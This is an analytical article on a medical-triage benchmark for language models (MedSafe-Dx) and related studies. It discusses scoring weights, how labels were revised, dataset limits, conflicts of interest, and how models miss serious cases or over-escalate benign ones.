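Cortico ran 20 models on 640 serious and 260 benign cases. The table shows nine of them and three simple policies.

| Rank | | Score | Serious cases missed | Wrong danger named | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 5.3% | 27.7% |
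| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.1 | 2.2% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| 3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.2 | 2.0% | 10.3% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 2.5% | 9.7% | 27.7% |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 13.6% | 40.4% |
| 17 | gpt-oss-120b | 33.6 | 7.7% | 19.1% | 43.1% |
| 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 15.0% | 17.7% | 16.9% |
| 19 | Llama 4 Maverick | 11.9 | 17.0% | 11.2% | 23.1% |
| 20 | Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 25.2% | 6.9% |
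| | Escalate everyone, right danger | 42.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Escalate everyone, same flag | 0 | 0% | 74.4% | 100% |
| | Never escalate | −301.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The gaps between the top five models are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 is clearly more prone to false alarms than the leaders. It missed 13 serious cases, the same number as GPT-6.1 Sol, but escalated about 105 benign patients, compared with 76 for Sol. Sol therefore distinguishes serious cases from benign ones better, and changing GPT-5.2's threshold couldn't make it distinguish them as well.

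Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has the lowest false-alarm rate in the table apart from the policy of never escalating. But it missed 316 of the 640 serious cases, and the penalty of 7 for each miss pushed its score far below zero.

The averages don't show that some models missed many cases of particular diseases. GPT-6.1 Sol and the related GPT-6 Astra each missed 11 of 25 cases of pancreatic cancer. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only 12 serious cases, but they included seven of the eight involving sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and five of the eight involving cluster headaches.

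Over-escalations also cluster by condition. Bronchitis and localised swelling account for 36 of the 260 benign cases, and most of the stronger models escalated nearly all of them. A model that escalates all 36 has an over-escalation rate of 14% even if it escalates no other benign case. The models may share an error here, or escalating these patients may be more justified than the labels imply.

### The labels and the competitors changed too

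GPT-5.2 fell from first place to ninth at least partly because new models were added. None of the eight models now above it was in the January test. Of the three models in both tests, GPT-5.2 still scores highest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b have swapped places.

If the new penalties had been applied to January's results without the requirement to name the right danger, GPT-5.2 would still have been near the top, almost tied with GPT-5 Chat for first place. Both would have had total penalties about 6% or 7% lower than escalating everyone. The other nine models would have had higher penalties than escalating everyone, if unusable answers on urgent cases count as misses.

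Cortico also changed what counts as a serious case. The January labels used the severity that DDXPlus gives each condition, from 1 (most severe) to 5. A patient counted as needing escalation if any of the dataset's three most likely diagnoses had a severity of 1 or 2. Of the 156 urgent patients, 76 qualified only because of their second or third diagnosis.

Doctors who reviewed the models' answers noticed that many supposed failures looked reasonable. Cortico then compared the labels for 150 cases with a reference based on medical literature. The labels differed from the reference in 37 of the 142 cases for which the reference had a decision.

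Most of the disagreements arose because patients with the same condition can be in very different degrees of danger. One patient had anaemia, black stools and a prescription for a blood thinner, a combination that suggests serious internal bleeding, but the old label was benign because uncomplicated anaemia is mild. Another patient had laryngitis and no trouble breathing, but counted as urgent because the dataset's software had suggested a dangerous throat infection.

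The new rules use each patient's symptoms and set a case aside when the description doesn't contain enough information for a reliable label. Cortico tested the rules on 250 new cases, where they failed three of its criteria. It then set aside the group that had caused most of the problems and drew another 250 cases. This time the labels agreed with the reference in 96.6% of decided cases, and Cortico dropped one rule that had performed badly.

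GPT-5.2's over-escalation rate fell from 71.3% to 40.4% between the two tests. The model was the same, so the drop presumably came from the new cases, labels and instructions. Some of the 67 patients whose escalation by GPT-5.2 was scored as needless in January may well have needed it. Under the audit's reference labels, 110 of the 150 cases needed escalation, and routine care was enough for only 32.

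### What zero and seven stand for

A program that escalated every patient and named the right danger each time would score 42.7, higher than five of the 20 models. It would have to read the cases to know which danger each serious patient faces. But it would not decide who needs escalation, which Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* describes as the subject of the test.

The policy can score 42.7 because naming the wrong danger accounts for 74.4 of the fixed flag's 174.4 points of cost. Cortico acknowledges that naming the wrong danger isn't a safety error. If it cost nothing, every policy of escalating everyone would score zero, and three models would score below that:

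| | Published score | Score if the named danger doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | −22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.9 | −42 |

Haiku and Maverick have positive published scores, but their decisions about whom to escalate are worse than escalating everybody. Requiring models to name a danger prevents them from doing well with one all-purpose warning, but it also makes the zero point easier to beat.

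The penalty of 7 for a miss is provisional. Cortico derived it by dividing the over-triage limit accepted in trauma care, 35%, by the under-triage limit, 5%. That ratio doesn't measure how much harm each kind of error does.

Changing the ratio moves GPT-5.2 by a few places. Based on the published error rates, it would rank 11th with a miss penalty of 5 and eighth with a penalty of 10, behind Claude Opus 5.5 in both cases. By the same threshold calculation that applies to any detector, escalating everyone would beat Opus on the escalation decision only if the miss penalty were more than about 39.

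The ratio also means something different in a clinic, where benign cases far outnumber serious ones. If 5% of cases are serious, weighting serious and benign cases equally as groups makes one missed serious case 133 times as bad as one needless escalation (7 × 95 ÷ 5). A doctor who thought a miss was only seven times as bad would find Opus too cautious for a clinic where 3% of cases are serious, because its false alarms would do more harm than never escalating anyone.

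If 5% of cases were serious, about one in six of the cases Opus escalated would be serious, compared with one in nine for GPT-5.2.

### Invented patients and AI-written answers

Every patient in DDXPlus is synthetic and has one of 49 conditions. The summaries contain no temperature, blood pressure, examination findings or test results, and the model can't ask questions. A two-week cancer referral and a same-day airway check both count as escalation. Some patients have odd combinations of symptoms, such as a sore throat with coughed-up blood.

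DDXPlus is public, so models may have been trained on it. A simple program that looks up the most similar patient in the public data can name the true condition 97.5% of the time without any medical knowledge. But a statistical program given the relationships between symptoms and conditions in DDXPlus scored only 12.8, so knowledge of the dataset probably isn't enough to explain the best scores.

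Setting aside uncertain cases made the labels more reliable, but it also made the test easier than real practice, where doctors have to treat the difficult patients too. The uncertain cases make up about a quarter of the dataset's adult patients. In Cortico's audit, 27.0% of the models' answers on these cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% on the cases that were kept.

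AI models wrote the reference used to check the rules. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth, reviewed the cases, and Fable settled their disagreements in both rounds of validation. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first, helped write the rules. These models may have an advantage if the benchmark reflects their judgement. Cortico marks all three on the leaderboard, and doctors are still checking the ratings.

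Such an advantage could affect the order at the top, but it's unlikely to explain the whole gap between the leaders and GPT-5.2. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro score within about five points of Opus, and neither had a stated part in building the test, although Sol may share some of the judgement of Astra, a related model.

Cortico also has commercial interests here. In *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem*, Van Oyen (2026) discloses that the company's intake software performs the kind of triage that MedSafe-Dx tests, and that its assistant for clinicians uses GPT-5.6 Terra, which ranks seventh. The company doesn't make any of the models. It has published its cases and scoring code, so anyone who distrusts the weight of 7 can recalculate the scores with another number.

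### An independent test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product. Doctors wrote 60 case descriptions and chose the right level of care for each, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. The researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and race to produce 960 responses.

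ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, in 51.6% of its responses to clear emergencies. It also recommended a doctor's visit in 64.8% of its responses about patients who could safely stay at home. It was therefore too cautious with mild cases and not cautious enough with severe ones, and no change to a single threshold would fix both problems. MedSafe-Dx couldn't detect this pattern because it has only one level of escalation.

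The cases in MedSafe-Dx lack test results, which may explain some of the false alarms. When ChatGPT Health had only symptoms and medical history, 95.3% of its responses about patients who could stay at home recommended more urgent care than needed. Adding measurements and examination findings cut that to 34.4%. For example, a negative throat swab can rule out an infection that would be possible from the symptoms alone.

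The figure for emergencies is less reliable than it looks. It comes from 64 responses to only four descriptions, two of asthma attacks and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as strokes, ChatGPT Health made no such errors.

The answer format also affects the measured failure rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four descriptions to six other models. With the original instructions, which required choosing one of four letters, the models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to choose a letter.

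Many of the free answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to an emergency department if a home test came back high or symptoms returned. The scoring allowed only one level of care per answer, so this advice was recorded as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who checked a small sample considered most of the answers safe. The experiment didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so it casts doubt on the 51.6% figure but doesn't provide a replacement.

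The over-triage result has held up better so far. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used the original cases to test a product for doctors. The product under-triaged only 12.5% of emergencies but over-triaged 68.0% of the patients who could stay at home, a slightly higher rate than ChatGPT Health's.

Language models don't always escalate this readily. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested six models on 50 descriptions of urological problems, half of them emergencies. The models recognised 93% to 100% of the emergencies and sent at most 4% of the other cases to an emergency department. Cai and colleagues calculated that always recommending the emergency department would have given the right level of care in half of the cases. The models averaged 89%, and mostly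 had difficulty deciding whether milder cases needed an outpatient appointment or could be watched at home.
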